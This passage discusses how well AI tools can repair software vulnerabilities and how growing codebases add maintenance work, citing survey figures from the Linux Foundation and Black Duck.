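AI repair will probably keep up best with flaws like SQL injection, where the right fix is nearly always the same and affects only a few lines. It will probably have more trouble with permissions and with updates that affect several systems. Those fixes need somebody who knows how the systems should behave, and many companies haven't given anyone the job. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 30% of teams had a dedicated person or group for AI security threats. Of those teams, 43% fixed most new alerts right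 away, compared with 23% of the rest. Companies with such a role may also have more money and better habits, so creating one might not produce the same difference.

Maintenance work is also growing. In the same survey, 60% said that AI tools had increased the number of outside packages in their code, and 16% said the opposite. Black Duck (2026) examined 947 commercial codebases and found that the average number of files per codebase had grown by 74% in a year. If flaws per file stay the same, a company whose code grows that quickly has to fix 74% more flaws a year to keep its backlog from growing faster than before.
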